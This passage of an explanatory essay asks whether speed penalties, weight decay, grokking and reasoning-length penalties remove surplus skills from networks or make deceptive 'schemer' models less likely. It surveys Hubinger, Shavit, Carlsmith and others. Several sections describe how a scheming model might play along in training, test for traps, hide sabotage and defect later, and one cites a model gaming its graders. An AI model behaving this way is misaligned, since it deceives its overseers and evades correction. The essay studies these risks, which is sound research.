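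The second assumption relies on the fact that a fast search doesn't always find a fast policy. The penalty applies to the whole circuit, including its search, and finding the fastest policy can take far more time than that policy saves. Suppose a 20-bit program solves a task in a million steps and a 40-bit program solves it in a thousand. A search that tries every program in order of length, for up to a million steps each, finds the slower program within about 2 trillion steps. A search that allows only a thousand steps per program can find the faster one, but needs about 2 quadrillion steps to cover all the 40-bit programs.

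Quick searches tend to find short programs because there are fewer to try. Hubinger also argues that the shortest program for a sufficiently complex task is likely to be deceptive, because many short programs are powerful search procedures with very simple goals, and few simple goals match what developers want. Many of these programs would benefit from doing well in training and defecting later. A speed penalty applied to the circuit from outside can therefore become a preference for simplicity inside it, a problem Hubinger calls "forwarding the guarantee". The claim about short programs is contested, and Hubinger notes that it does not carry over straightforwardly to actual machine learning.

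### Would the smallest circuit learn at all?

Rohin Shah, who was then writing a newsletter on alignment research, doubted the first assumption. Developers use machine learning to recognize images because they can't write a good program directly, but such a program would run faster than one that has to learn first. The fastest program might check which task it faces and run a hardcoded policy for it. Shah applied the original reason for optimism to learning as well. If a demand for speed removes deception as needless computation, it should also remove the search and leave only the result.

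Hubinger replied that some families of problems are too large for a program to store all the answers, such as minimizing any convex function it receives. A convex function has a bowl-shaped graph, so going downhill always leads towards its lowest value. Hubinger would be surprised if gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step downhill, weren't close to the fastest method. Shah agreed that no table could cover infinitely many inputs, but still expected the fastest program to combine very good heuristics. On this view, people resort to learning when they don't know enough about a problem to write the heuristics down.

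The convex example makes it plausible that the smallest program sometimes runs a search, but this search returns a list of numbers, which cannot have aims. Hubinger's counterexample also requires the search to return a policy sophisticated enough to deceive.

Another commenter pointed out that the proof uses no property of deception. Every step still works if "deceptive" is replaced with "rude". If the smallest circuit for a family of tasks is rude on one task, the smallest circuit for the merged task is rude too. The proof doesn't use the fact that the circuit searches, either. It shows that the question about a family of tasks is equivalent to the question about a single task, since a family can also have just one member. Hubinger agreed that the result was more general, but said the account of search was meant to make the assumptions plausible. That is a fair defence, but the conclusion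 remains conditional because Hubinger did not produce a family of tasks that satisfies both assumptions.

### Charging for length and time together

Real training favours simplicity to some degree, so a penalty on running time is never the only pressure on a program. In *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022), Yonadav Shavit compared three imaginary programs with the same search procedure and knowledge of the world.

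| Program | What it stores besides the shared parts | What it does in each run besides planning the task |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | A goal close to the developers' | Looks up that goal |
| Slow deceptive | A very simple goal of its own | Works out that it should play along, then works out what the developers want |
| Fast deceptive | Both goals and a test for whether training is over | Runs the test, then looks up the developers' goal |

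The fast deceptive program might test for something that developers cannot fake, such as the factors of a number too large to factor. It is longer and slightly slower than the honest program, so it is penalized more for both length and time. The slow deceptive program may be shorter than the honest one, but it takes more time. Which of the two deceptive programs is penalized less overall depends on how bits of length are weighed against steps of running time. Shavit guesses that storing a fact is usually penalized less than rediscovering it in every run, because rediscovery also involves considering wrong candidates.

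Suppose the honest program is 1,000 bits longer than the deceptive one but takes 10,000 steps instead of 20,000. With a penalty of a fifth of a bit per step, the deceptive program's extra steps add 2,000 bits to its score, so the honest program wins. With a penalty of a twentieth of a bit, they add 500 bits and the deceptive program wins. Levin's measure adds only one bit when the number of steps doubles, so the deceptive program wins by 999 bits. Shavit's argument therefore needs a penalty closer to proportional to the number of steps.

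Shavit suggests giving a model very little time to think, then adding more in small increments until it performs well. If the honest program is the quickest of the three, it should be the first to perform well enough. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, a survey of this debate, gives two reasons to doubt that the method would work for varied tasks. The method could use too much computation to be competitive, and one increment might make several kinds of program feasible at once.

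It also matters whether developers limit a program's average or worst-case running time, a point the survey credits to Paul Colognese's *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* (2022). Under a cap of 1,000 steps, a deceptive program that needs only 200 for an easy input could use the other 800 for deception without exceeding the cap. Those extra steps would raise its average running time, so a penalty on the average would count against them.

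Memory weakens the case further, because a deceptive program that has worked out what the developers want can store the answer, spreading the extra computation over all its later runs. Shavit therefore recommends avoiding memory that lasts from one training episode to the next. The argument also doesn't cover a model that picks up a bad goal early in training and then protects it. It doesn't guarantee that the honest program is safe either, because a goal that is close to the developers' in training may lead to quite different behavior outside it.

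One commenter objected that trained networks probably don't contain a search procedure with a separate, replaceable goal. Shavit answered that if the goal is instead a large set of heuristics, storing a second goal takes even more space, which makes the fast deceptive program less likely.

Hubinger's *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022) raises the problems of memory, the unknown exchange rate and the inner search, as well as problems with performance. For example, suppose a model has to predict how balls bounce in a box, and in training most balls only hit their neighbours. The fastest program checks only for collisions between neighbours, so it fails once the balls mix. A program chosen for shortness would be more likely to have one general rule for any two balls.

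The post and the later survey reply to most of these objections. Training data with enough mixing would teach the general rule. Penalizing circuit size doesn't require choosing how to weigh program length against speed, because a count of gates already penalizes length, though nobody knows whether the resulting balance discourages deception.

Another objection is that the smallest network that fits its training data exactly often does badly on new data. The reply is to penalize depth instead of size, since networks with very different ratios of width to depth can perform equally well. But the survey treats the inner search as the central unsolved problem. James Lucassen tried restricting circuits to a branching tree shape, but such circuits were too limited for interesting tasks.

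Hubinger came to doubt that a speed penalty could solve such problems by itself, but still thought that putting more weight on speed would probably make systems safer, though possibly less competitive.

### How much the extra reasoning costs

Joe Carlsmith tried to estimate how much extra reasoning deception requires in the report *Scheming AIs* (2023). A schemer, Carlsmith's word for a deceptive model, has to work out that performing well in training serves its goal. It also has to keep checking whether the time has come to act against its developers. If it sabotages their work before then, it has to hide the sabotage too.

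It may be easy for a program with a hidden goal to work out that it should play along. Checking for a real chance to act on that goal is harder when developers set traps. Carlsmith compares it to choosing a moment to steal in a place where the police constantly stage fake opportunities. Sabotage adds much more work, because a saboteur in the Manhattan Project could not just behave like any other employee, as a spy pretending to be loyal could.

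Carlsmith supposes that a network can take up to 10,000 steps in sequence per input and that deciding to play along takes a chain of reasoning at least ten steps long, or about 0.1 percent of the computation. However, a schemer may save space by having a simpler goal. Carlsmith assumes that representing a concept such as honesty takes at most a million parameters out of a trillion, or 0.0001 percent. As a share of the total, the extra time is a thousand times the space saved, so Carlsmith's best guess is that speed counts against schemers more than simplicity counts for them.

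This calculation compares a percentage of computation with a percentage of the parameters, so it only works if a percent of each matters about equally. Carlsmith calls it hazy. Reasoning about its goal would slow a network less if the network did it in parallel with the task or stored the conclusion.

Even if Carlsmith's numbers are right, training may not be sensitive enough for 0.1 percent more computation to matter. Carlsmith thinks larger differences, such as in when developers stop training or how much written reasoning they allow a model, could easily outweigh it.

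Suppose a company simply compares finished models, and the cost per query varies by about 1 percent between versions for unrelated reasons. By a rough calculation, the company would need about 800 versions with the hidden reasoning and 800 without it to detect a 0.1 percent difference in the average. With a 5 percent difference, one of each would usually be enough. So deception would have to raise the cost per query by at least about as much as the ordinary variation between models before this kind of selection reliably removed it.

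A penalty inside the training objective acts at every step, so it could remove smaller amounts of wasted computation. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* (2025) suggests that it would probably still fail for models like DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned through trial and error to write out long reasoning before answering. In the essay's proposed test, developers would start such a model with a habit of beginning its reasoning with a short passage of scheming, then train it about as much as DeepSeek did. The essay gives a 75 percent chance that the habit would survive, even with a mild penalty on length.

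Suppose, for example, that a correct answer earns 1 point and the penalty for reasoning is 0.1 points per 10,000 words. A 50-word passage of scheming would then lose 0.0005 points, which one extra correct answer in every 2,000 problems would offset.

The essay does say that speed helps indirectly. The same parameters produce a model's quick answers and its long reasoning. Quick answers leave little time to scheme, and a model that behaves well in them will probably have similar habits when it thinks for longer. Partly because of this and the influence of human text, the essay lowers its estimate of the chance that the first AI systems able to speed up alignment research tenfold will be schemers from about 25 percent to about 15 percent.

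The essay relies partly on the claim that current models show no scheming in their written reasoning during regular training. One commenter disputed this, citing an OpenAI model that tried at length to guess how its graders would score it. The reply was that those examples came from prompts that pointed the model towards breaking rules.

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris agree in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) that speed might count against schemers. A model that seeks reward directly needs one less step of reasoning than a schemer, and a collection of task-specific habits may be faster still. But a schemer could use the same fast habits for most of its work, so scheming would slow it very little on average. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) adds that reinforcement learning can even strengthen behaviour that depends on oversight, without any demonstrations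 of it in training.

### Which services the counterexample threatens

Hubinger's counterexample needs a task so varied that learning a policy during use takes fewer computing resources than storing one. Reading number plates doesn't vary that much, because the characters and layouts change slowly and one stored policy can handle nearly all of them. A general assistant that picks up new jobs from a few examples is much closer to the kind of task Hubinger describes. Making the model smaller doesn't rule the problem out. Hubinger cites work by Ortega and colleagues in which limited capacity is one of the conditions under which a model can begin to learn during use without being set a learning task.

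A delivery planner is an intermediate case. Learned search is useful there because the addresses change, but the search returns only a route, which has no aims, so this kind of variety is not enough for the counterexample. The planner would have to search for new ways of planning, which is much less useful in a service with one stable job.

Narrow services also tend to have few kinds of reward. Mallen and Shlegeris expect a model to develop general motives partly because they help in situations where it has no learned habits to follow. If developers use only a handful of reward functions, a separate motive for each may be enough. Developers can also erase a narrow service's memory after every job, which prevents a deceptive program from spreading its extra computation over many jobs. A personal assistant would be much less useful without memory.

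Knowledge probably makes the largest difference. Shavit gives all three programs the same knowledge of the outside world, on the assumption that training made it useful for the task. Carlsmith similarly assumes, for the figure of 0.0001 percent, that the model already has a sophisticated picture of the world. A number-plate reader doesn't need facts about developers, training or deployment, so a deceptive version would have to store them solely to deceive, and they could easily take up more space than the reader itself. But if a company builds its reader by adapting a general model, most of those facts are already there.

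## Does ordinary training charge a network for machinery it does not use?

The penalties on size and running time discussed so far apply to programs that can vary in length and speed. But a neural network's developers fix its number of layers and parameters before training, and training changes only the values of the parameters. Nora Belrose raised this objection while defending *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), an essay in which Belrose and Quintin Pope attacked a well-known argument for expecting AI systems to scheme. Belrose argued that theories about speed priors and smallest circuits don't apply to deep learning because it adjusts one calculation of fixed size and running time. Hubinger replied that it is easy to restrict such theories to programs of a single size, and Belrose asked for an example.

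Belrose's point about running time holds for a standard network. Such a network reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses nearly every parameter on every token, with about two arithmetic operations per parameter. A model with 7 billion parameters therefore performs about 14 billion operations per token, whatever the text is about. Setting parameters to zero doesn't save time on ordinary hardware, which takes as long to multiply by zero as by any other number. A translator of this kind would run no faster if training removed all its knowledge of tax law.

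Once developers have fixed a network's size, surplus capability does not add to its running time. In the notation of Drexler's argument, ΔR is zero, so the penalty λΔR is zero however high the developers set λ. The premise that surplus capability requires extra resources therefore fails for running time.

The number of layers limits how many steps a network can take in sequence, but this limit doesn't reward the network for using fewer. A 40-layer network runs all 40 layers even when a calculation needs only 5.

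Even in a network of fixed size, training tends to replace surplus skills when there is too little capacity for everything that would help in training, because those skills take up capacity that needed ones could use. This pressure weakens as spare capacity grows, and it is close to zero when a company adapts a general model with billions of parameters to answer questions about train times.

### Idle experts

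Some large language models carry this much further. In a mixture-of-experts model, certain layers contain many parallel blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small component, the router, picks a few of them for each token. The rest stay inactive until the router picks them for another token.

Suppose a model has 4 billion parameters that every token uses, plus 64 experts of 1 billion parameters each, and the router picks two experts per token. The model has 68 billion parameters, but each token uses only 6 billion of them, or about 9 percent. Doubling the number of experts raises the total to 132 billion, but each token still uses 6 billion. At two bytes per parameter, the memory needed rises from 136 to 264 gigabytes, while the computation hardly changes.

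Surplus capacity in such a model therefore takes up memory but adds very little time or electricity per query. The memory matters less in a busy data centre, where thousands of simultaneous users share it, than on a phone, which may not have 264 gigabytes available. Training doesn't push towards fewer experts either. Developers often add a term to the objective that encourages an even spread of tokens among the experts, so an unused expert tends to receive tokens.

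### How weight decay charges

Weight decay is the most common explicit charge in ordinary training, and it does apply to unused parameters. At each step, training replaces a weight w with

w − η(g + λw) = (1 − ηλ)w − ηg

Here η (eta) is the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves, and g is the gradient, the rate at which the loss rises as w increases. The symbol λ is now the strength of the decay, which plays much the same role as Drexler's weight on resources. If the task never uses w, g is zero and each step multiplies w by (1 − ηλ).

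A learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1 are plausible values for a large language model. At these values, each step multiplies an unused weight by 0.99997, so the weight halves in about 23,000 steps and falls to 5 percent of its original size after 100,000. A fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps would leave an unused weight at 97 percent of its starting size.

Weight decay acts at the wrong time for Drexler's purposes. Most of it happens while a general model is first trained, when the data include verse and tax law and the weights for both are in use. Those skills become surplus only when a company adapts the model to translation, and that stage has too few steps for decay to do much. Many companies also fine-tune with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, so decay doesn't affect the old skills at all.

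Even a long training run would preserve any weights that a surplus skill shares with the task. A weight settles where g = −λw, the point at which the task's gradient exactly offsets the decay. Suppose a translation model's ability to write limericks depends on a million weights, and translation also uses 950,000 of them. Gradients from translation keep those 950,000 in place, and only the other 50,000 shrink. The model's limericks may get worse, but a little training on verse could probably restore the skill.

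The 50,000 private weights don't vanish quickly either. Each step removes a fixed proportion of a weight, so the weight approaches zero without reaching it, and the pattern among the weights survives at a smaller scale. A different penalty, L1, subtracts a fixed amount instead. If that amount were 0.00003 per step, an unused weight of 0.03 would reach zero after 1,000 steps. But L1 also subtracts that amount from small weights that the task uses.

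Ordinary weight decay sometimes behaves like L1. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* analyses parts of a transformer, the design behind most language models, in which training adjusts two matrices that the network multiplies together. If each matrix were a single number, a connection of strength 0.01 would have the smallest decay penalty (half the sum of the squared weights) when both weights were 0.1. That penalty would be 0.01, which is 200 times the 0.00005 penalty on a single weight of 0.01. Decay therefore penalizes weak connections relatively heavily when they are made from two weights, and it tends to eliminate the weakest ones instead of merely shrinking them.

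So ordinary training does some pruning, but slowly. With the same learning rate and decay as before, an unused product of two weights still takes about 11,500 steps to halve.

### What a small weight norm measures

A network's weight norm is the overall size of its weights. It matters whether a small norm corresponds to a short program or a fast one, because pressure toward short programs can favour learned search, while pressure toward fast ones discourages it.

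Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved that the smallest weight norm of a network that computes a function is tied to the length of the shortest program for that function. The theorem covers networks that apply the same layer as many times as they need and store each weight with fixed precision. If the shortest program has K bits, the smallest norm, suitably scaled, approaches K/log₂K as K grows, which is about 50,000 for a million bits. Repeating the layer more often adds nothing to the norm, so penalizing the norm penalizes description length but not running time. In the earlier maze example, that combination favoured the general path-finder over the stored route.

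Musat's equivalence holds only for the best possible network, which gradient descent may never reach. It also requires that the network can repeat a layer, which a standard network cannot do while it processes one token.

Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, found a connection with circuit size instead. Jacot studied residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to a running result, and defined a measure that multiplies the size of each parameter by its influence on the output. A network with a low score can lose most of its connections with little change in what it computes. Minimizing the measure leads to a circuit whose size is at most roughly the square of the smallest possible. This is a loose guarantee, since the circuit could have about a million gates when a thousand would be enough.

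Jacot's measure also differs from ordinary weight decay because, in its simplest version, parameters that don't affect the outputs for the training inputs add nothing to it. Deleting dormant machinery would leave those outputs unchanged, but it wouldn't lower the measure, so training under this measure creates no pressure to delete that machinery.

A developer could instead penalize unused machinery directly. *Training Trace Priors*, a set of working notes on deceptive models, proposes a way to do this for Boolean circuits. Developers would record each gate's outputs during training and penalize any gate that had not produced both 0 and 1 at least a set number of times. The penalty would apply to a mechanism that stays dormant until training ends, because it would contain gates that never switch during training.

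Commenters soon found ways around it. A circuit could contain a mirrored copy of itself and choose between the two at random, so that every gate switches about half the time. That doubles the circuit's size, so a size penalty would count against it. A circuit that interprets another program line by line is a harder case, because the dormant check could run on different gates each time, and all of them would appear active.

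One commenter suggested weight decay as a simpler way to make a network lose what it doesn't use. The notes' author replied that a mechanism could survive this too if each of its weights was sometimes useful. The commenter doubted that training would produce such an arrangement, since the extra weights would also be penalized. The author thought an interpreter might arise for innocent reasons, because it lets a network reuse higher-level operations.

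The discussion also included a much simpler example of surplus capability. A network trained only to add single digits may use the same mechanism to compute 10 + 2. Every part of that mechanism was in use during training, so penalizing idle parts could not have prevented the extra ability.

### Grokking

Grokking is the best-studied case of weight decay removing machinery from a network. The network first memorizes its training examples and fails on new ones. Much later, without any additional training data, it starts getting new ones right too.

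*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) works out in detail what happens inside a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 + 20 = 7. The network trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The finished network turned each number into positions on circles and added by rotating, at five different frequencies. When the researchers removed everything except those frequencies from its outputs, its loss fell by 70 percent, so the rest had been making its predictions worse.

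Training had three phases. By epoch 1,400 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the network had memorized its examples. From then until about epoch 9,400, it built the rotation method but still did badly on new pairs. In the clean-up phase, which lasted until epoch 14,000, the total size of the weights dropped sharply, the memorized answers faded, and accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100 percent. Without weight decay or some other regularization, these networks did not grok.

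Weight decay was very strong in this experiment. The learning rate was 0.001 and the decay coefficient was 1, so an unused weight would halve every 693 steps. Each epoch was a single step, and over the 4,600 steps of the clean-up such a weight would shrink to 1 percent of its starting size. With the language-model values above, the same shrinkage would take about 153,000 steps.

The memorized answers were also not surplus in the usual sense, since they were correct on the training examples. The network dropped them because it had learned a general method that gave the same results with smaller weights. That method could also add the 70 percent of pairs the network had never seen, which training did not require. In this case, the penalty on large weights led the network to keep the more general ability.

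Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, set out why this happens and when it should reverse. In their terms, a circuit is a mechanism inside the network, and an efficient circuit produces confident answers with small weights. A memorizing circuit has to store more with each new example, while a general circuit handles new examples without changing. If memorizing took one unit of weight per example and the general circuit took 1,000 units in total, memorizing would be more efficient below 1,000 examples and less efficient above.

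To test this, the researchers trained networks on random answers, which a network can only memorize. As the number of examples grew, these networks needed larger weights to reach a given level of confidence, while the weights needed by networks that used the general method stayed the same size.

The theory also predicted that a network could lose its ability to add pairs outside its training set. Varma and colleagues trained networks on every pair until they added perfectly, then continued training on a small subset. If the subset was small enough, accuracy on the other pairs fell to near zero, an effect they named ungrokking. The change was abrupt at a critical subset size, which did not depend on the strength of the weight decay. Close to that size, both circuits can contribute to the network's answers. Of 200 networks trained from scratch on 1,500 to 2,050 examples, at least six ended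 up partly general, and one of these got 83 percent of new sums right.

Ungrokking is the grokking finding that most directly supports Drexler's argument. A network stopped showing a general skill after further training on a narrow task with a penalty on large weights. But the task had to be so narrow, roughly a tenth of the possible sums, that memorizing the answers incurred a smaller penalty than using a general method. Few services receive the same short list of inputs indefinitely. Near-zero accuracy could also mean either that the rotation method was gone or that stronger memorized answers overrode it. A relearning test could tell these apart.

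### How strong the charge has to be

*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) shows that the outcome of training depends heavily on the strength of the weight decay. It reports 7,560 training runs on addition modulo 23, each with a different combination of learning rate and decay, and gives one example setting for each outcome. The formula above gives the time an unused weight would take to halve at each of these settings.

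| Outcome | Learning rate | Weight decay | Steps for an unused weight to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorizes only | 0.87 | 0.000033 | 24,200 |
| Generalizes | 2.36 | 0.000118 | 2,500 |
| Learns, then forgets | 1.43 | 0.00125 | 390 |

In the memorizing example, the penalty on an unused weight is almost the same as in the language-model calculation. A penalty of that strength was not enough to remove memorized answers here, though the networks are too different for a close comparison. In the last example, the decay was about ten times stronger than in the generalizing one, and the network lost even what it had learned about its training examples. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) also describes memorization under weak decay and collapse under strong decay.

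A developer who wanted to use weight decay to keep a service lean would therefore have to find a fairly narrow range of settings, which depends on the network's design. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), the best weight decay for a transformer was 5,000 times as strong as the best for a simpler network.

Weak decay may only slow the process. *Omnigrok* (2022) predicted that the time to generalize would be inversely proportional to the strength of the decay. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026) tested the role of weight size more directly. The team recorded the weight norm at which a small network normally generalized, then trained copies from the same starting point while holding the norm at a chosen multiple of that value. The copies still generalized, but the time they took grew exponentially with the norm. Holding the norm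 10 percent higher roughly doubled the time.

If training stops at a deadline, a network that would have generalized later can look like one that never would. In *Too Big to Think* (2025), a transformer learned some addition and subtraction problems with about 98 percent accuracy but still got none of a held-out type right after 1.5 million training steps. It might have generalized eventually, but few developers would train it for longer to find out.

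*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) tracked 14 runs with a clear delay between memorization and generalization. In every run, the weight norm was lower at generalization than at memorization, typically 42 percent of its earlier value. But other results challenge the idea that weight decay causes grokking. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) describes networks that grokked on modular arithmetic without weight decay while their weights grew. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) lists earlier cases of the same kind, including one with images of handwritten digits.

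Varma and colleagues knew that grokking can occur without weight decay and considered their explanation incomplete. They suspected that gradient descent itself favours general circuits, and that weight decay adds to this effect. If so, ordinary training mildly favours efficient mechanisms even without an explicit penalty. That would strengthen the premise that training penalizes inefficiency, but the pressure would still favour whichever mechanism is most efficient, which is usually the general one when data is plentiful.

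Language models rarely show one sudden change like this. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) followed a mixture-of-experts model through its main training and found that different groups of data moved from memorization to generalization at different times. As they did, examples took more similar routes through the experts, and so shared more of the network. One would expect this if general mechanisms were replacing special ones. It is much harder for training to penalize a skill separately when that skill shares its experts with the task.

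### Why rare features are cheap

The same sharing happens on a smaller scale within a layer. A layer represents a piece of text as a long list of numbers, and a feature, such as "this word is French", corresponds to a direction in the space those numbers define. A layer with 4,000 numbers has at most 4,000 directions that are all at right angles to each other, but it has far more that are nearly so, and a network can use these to store many more features than the layer has dimensions. Researchers call this superposition.

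Superposition causes interference between features. Suppose a translator's layer has one feature for grammatical gender and another for the rhythm of limericks, and their directions overlap by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Whenever the limerick feature is active at full strength, it shifts the reading for gender by 0.1, a squared error of 0.01. The average squared error is one hundred-millionth if limericks turn up in one token in a million, and zero if the translation service never sees a limerick.

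The overlap also means that an active gender feature produces a false limerick reading of 0.1, but the network can ignore this by responding only to readings above, say, 0.2. A rarely used feature therefore takes up very little of the capacity the task needs, and training on translation alone gives the network almost no reason to remove it. Keeping the feature interferes more with the task when many features are active at once or when the layer is small, because the directions then have to overlap more.

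Superposition also makes weight decay less effective at removing machinery the network does not use. According to a tentative note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of articles on the insides of neural networks, if two neighbouring layers hold features in superposition, the weights between them must be in superposition too. A single weight then carries parts of many connections. If any of those connections matters to the task, gradients from the task keep the weight from decaying, which also preserves the fragments of other skills it carries.

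Developers can get more separable mechanisms by training for them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues forced most of the weights in their language models to be exactly zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They could then isolate the small part of the model responsible for a given task, and its neurons often corresponded to recognizable concepts. Their constraint was much harsher than ordinary weight decay, and they used it to make the models understandable, not to remove skills.

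### Paying for time in written reasoning

A language model's running time is fixed per token, but the number of tokens varies. When a model reasons in writing before it answers, each additional token takes another pass through the network. Current training can therefore penalize running time by penalizing longer reasoning, and some developers do this.

In its simplest form, a length-penalized reward is

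reward = C − βL

where C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, L is the number of tokens, and β (beta) is the charge per token. Further reasoning is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than β for each extra token. A developer can also set a limit and give no reward to answers that exceed it. Both versions charge in proportion to time or cut it off outright, and so are much stricter than the logarithmic charge in Levin's measure.

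*DRP* (Jiang, Li and Ferraro, 2025) compares several ways to shorten a model's reasoning. ThinkPrune uses reinforcement learning (trial-and-error training guided by a reward) with a token limit that tightens over time. CoT-Valve fine-tunes a model on progressively shorter chains of reasoning. In DRP, the paper's own method, a larger model edits a smaller model's reasoning by deleting, merging and rewriting steps, and the smaller model then trains on the edited version. Only ThinkPrune explicitly penalizes long reasoning during training.

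The researchers tested two small models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. One test was GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems that also supplied some of DRP's training problems. The others were MATH500 and AIME, a difficult math competition. Each cell gives the average number of tokens and the result.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 (30 problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, original | 1,443; 70.7% | 3,276; 80.4% | 10,484; 6 solved |
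| with ThinkPrune | 712; 80.0% | 2,006; 79.2% | 5,745; 9 solved |
| with DRP | 721; 83.4% | 2,122; 82.0% | 6,135; 10 solved |
| 7 billion, original | 917; 91.7% | 2,486; 92.4% | 8,674; 15 solved |
| with CoT-Valve | 364; 90.8% | 1,975; 89.4% | 6,315; 13 solved |
| with DRP | 328; 94.1% | 1,781; 93.0% | 4,966; 15 solved |

ThinkPrune cut the smaller model's tokens by 39 to 51 percent. Its accuracy rose on two of the tests and fell by about a point on MATH500. DRP cut tokens by 28 to 64 percent without lowering accuracy. Much of the original reasoning was evidently unnecessary, and some of it did harm, since Jiang and colleagues observed models repeating themselves until they ran out of space. With CoT-Valve, the larger model lost three points on MATH500 and solved two fewer problems on AIME. Two problems out of 30 could easily be chance, but the drop on both tests suggests that some of the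 removed steps were useful.

These results show that DRP shortened the models' answers, not that it removed any ability. The larger model wrote about nine times as many tokens on AIME as on GSM8K before DRP and about 15 times as many after, so it could still reason at length and did so on harder problems. MATH500 and AIME, which Jiang and colleagues describe as out of domain, both consist of math problems, so a model could have forgotten how to write verse or explain tax law without any change in these scores.

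There is little reason to expect that DRP's training removed skills the model doesn't use. A penalty on tokens applies only to what a model writes, and an unused skill adds no tokens. DRP also used LoRA for fine-tuning, which left the original parameters unchanged. A length penalty may well discourage a translation service from long digressions, and to that extent it leaves less time for the daydreaming that Drexler wanted to rule out. But if users ask for a limerick, the service can probably still write one, and a limerick is too short to incur much of a penalty.

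## Can a narrow skill be learned without broad training?

A penalty on unused skills would also hinder learning if a network needs some of those skills to learn its task. Pupils learn subtraction before long division, although an adult who uses long division at work may never face a subtraction problem on its own. Drexler's formula assumes that a developer can find the leanest system. If training can't reach that system directly, the developer may have to train for breadth even when the final task is narrow.

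### Learning a hard skill through easier ones

Michaud and colleagues tested this with compositional multitask sparse parity, the odd-or-even task from their pruning experiment. The input consists of control bits, which are the switches, and task bits. Each control bit that is on selects its own set of task bits, and the network has to output whether the sum of all the selected bits is odd or even.

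Suppose there are two control bits and six task bits. The first control bit selects the first three task bits, and the second selects the last three. If the task bits are 1 1 0 0 1 0 and only the first control bit is on, the selected bits sum to 2, so the answer is "even". If only the second is on, the sum is 1 and the answer is "odd". If both are on, all six task bits count, so the sum is 3 and the answer is "odd". The researchers call a problem atomic if one control bit is on and composite if more than one is.

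The main experiment used four control bits and 64 task bits, and each control bit selected four task bits. The composite problem, with all four control bits on, depended on 16 task bits. The researchers trained 40 networks on an equal mixture of the four atomic problems and the composite one. Within 2 billion examples, 27 of them learned the composite problem, and most of those 27 needed fewer than 200 million. None of the 40 networks trained on the composite problem alone learned it within 2 billion examples.

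The composite problem is hard to learn directly because finding only some of the 16 relevant bits doesn't improve accuracy. A network that has found 15 of them does no better than guessing, since the missing bit reverses the answer half the time. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, and small changes to the network give almost no information about which is right. An atomic problem has only about 635,000 possible choices of four positions. A network that can solve all four atomic problems needs just one more step to solve the composite problem, because the total is odd exactly when an odd number of the four sums are odd.

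Michaud and colleagues suggest that the network computes the four sums in its first hidden layer and combines them in its second. Networks with two hidden layers did learn the composite problem much faster than networks with one. But 19 of 40 networks with a single hidden layer also learned it from the mixture, even though they had no second layer to combine the sums. The easier problems must therefore also help in some other way, which the researchers noted but did not explain.

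The researchers also knew which easier problems to include. A company that wants a model to answer letters about insurance claims can't list the simpler skills involved, so its safest choice is to train the model on a bit of everything. Michaud and colleagues think effects like this may partly explain why general models do so well at narrow tasks.

However, they call their own task "fairly contrived" and point out that self-driving cars don't need training on a broad collection of text. Parity is also close to a worst case because, unlike most useful skills, it gives no partial credit. A translator with half the vocabulary gets some sentences right, and training can build on that.

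### Specialist models with little specialist text

Researchers at Apple ran a more realistic comparison in *Need a Small Specialized Language Model?* (Grangier, Katharopoulos and colleagues, 2024). They trained models with 126 million parameters for nine kinds of text, including legal documents, medical abstracts and subtitles, and measured their perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better.

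| Training | 1 million specialist tokens | 8 million | 64 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| General web text only | 33.0 | 33.0 | 33.0 |
| Specialist text only | 227.1 | 45.6 | 17.6 |
| Web text, then specialist text | 18.2 | 14.8 | 12.0 |

With ten books of specialist text, a model trained on that text alone performed very poorly, and training on general web text first reduced perplexity by a factor of 12. With 64 times as much specialist text, general training first reduced perplexity by a factor of only 1.5. A large part of the web text's benefit therefore came from its volume, although general training still helped.

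The best small models used general data selectively. The team sorted the web text into 1,024 clusters by content and sampled from each cluster in proportion to its share of the specialist text. They trained a new model on this selection and then fine-tuned it. With a million specialist tokens, this model did better than a fine-tuned general model six times its size. This supports Drexler, since the small model did well after training on text close to its field.

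The drawback is that each field needs its own training run, as *Soup-of-Experts* (2025) also points out. In the Apple experiments, a run took up to 130 GPU-hours (hours of work by one processor). A shared small model took up to 530, plus about a minute of fine-tuning per field when specialist text was scarcest. At those rates, fifty fields would take about 6,500 GPU-hours with separate models and 531 with a shared one, though the separate models would be better. The team tested only how well the models predicted text, not how well they did tasks such as answering questions.

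In *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains*, some of the same researchers later studied how much shared training specialist models need (Seto, Ablin and colleagues, 2026). They divided web text into 16 domains, trained one model on all of them, then made 16 copies and continued training each copy on one domain. At 1.3 billion parameters, specialists that skipped the shared stage did much worse than a single model trained on everything for the same total number of tokens. A shared stage of about 40 billion tokens was enough for the specialists to match the single model.

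With a larger budget of 720 billion tokens, the researchers used 340 billion for the shared stage. The specialists' perplexity on five kinds of technical and legal text was 9.33 percent lower on average than the single model's. Some broad training was clearly useful, but more than half of the training could be narrow.

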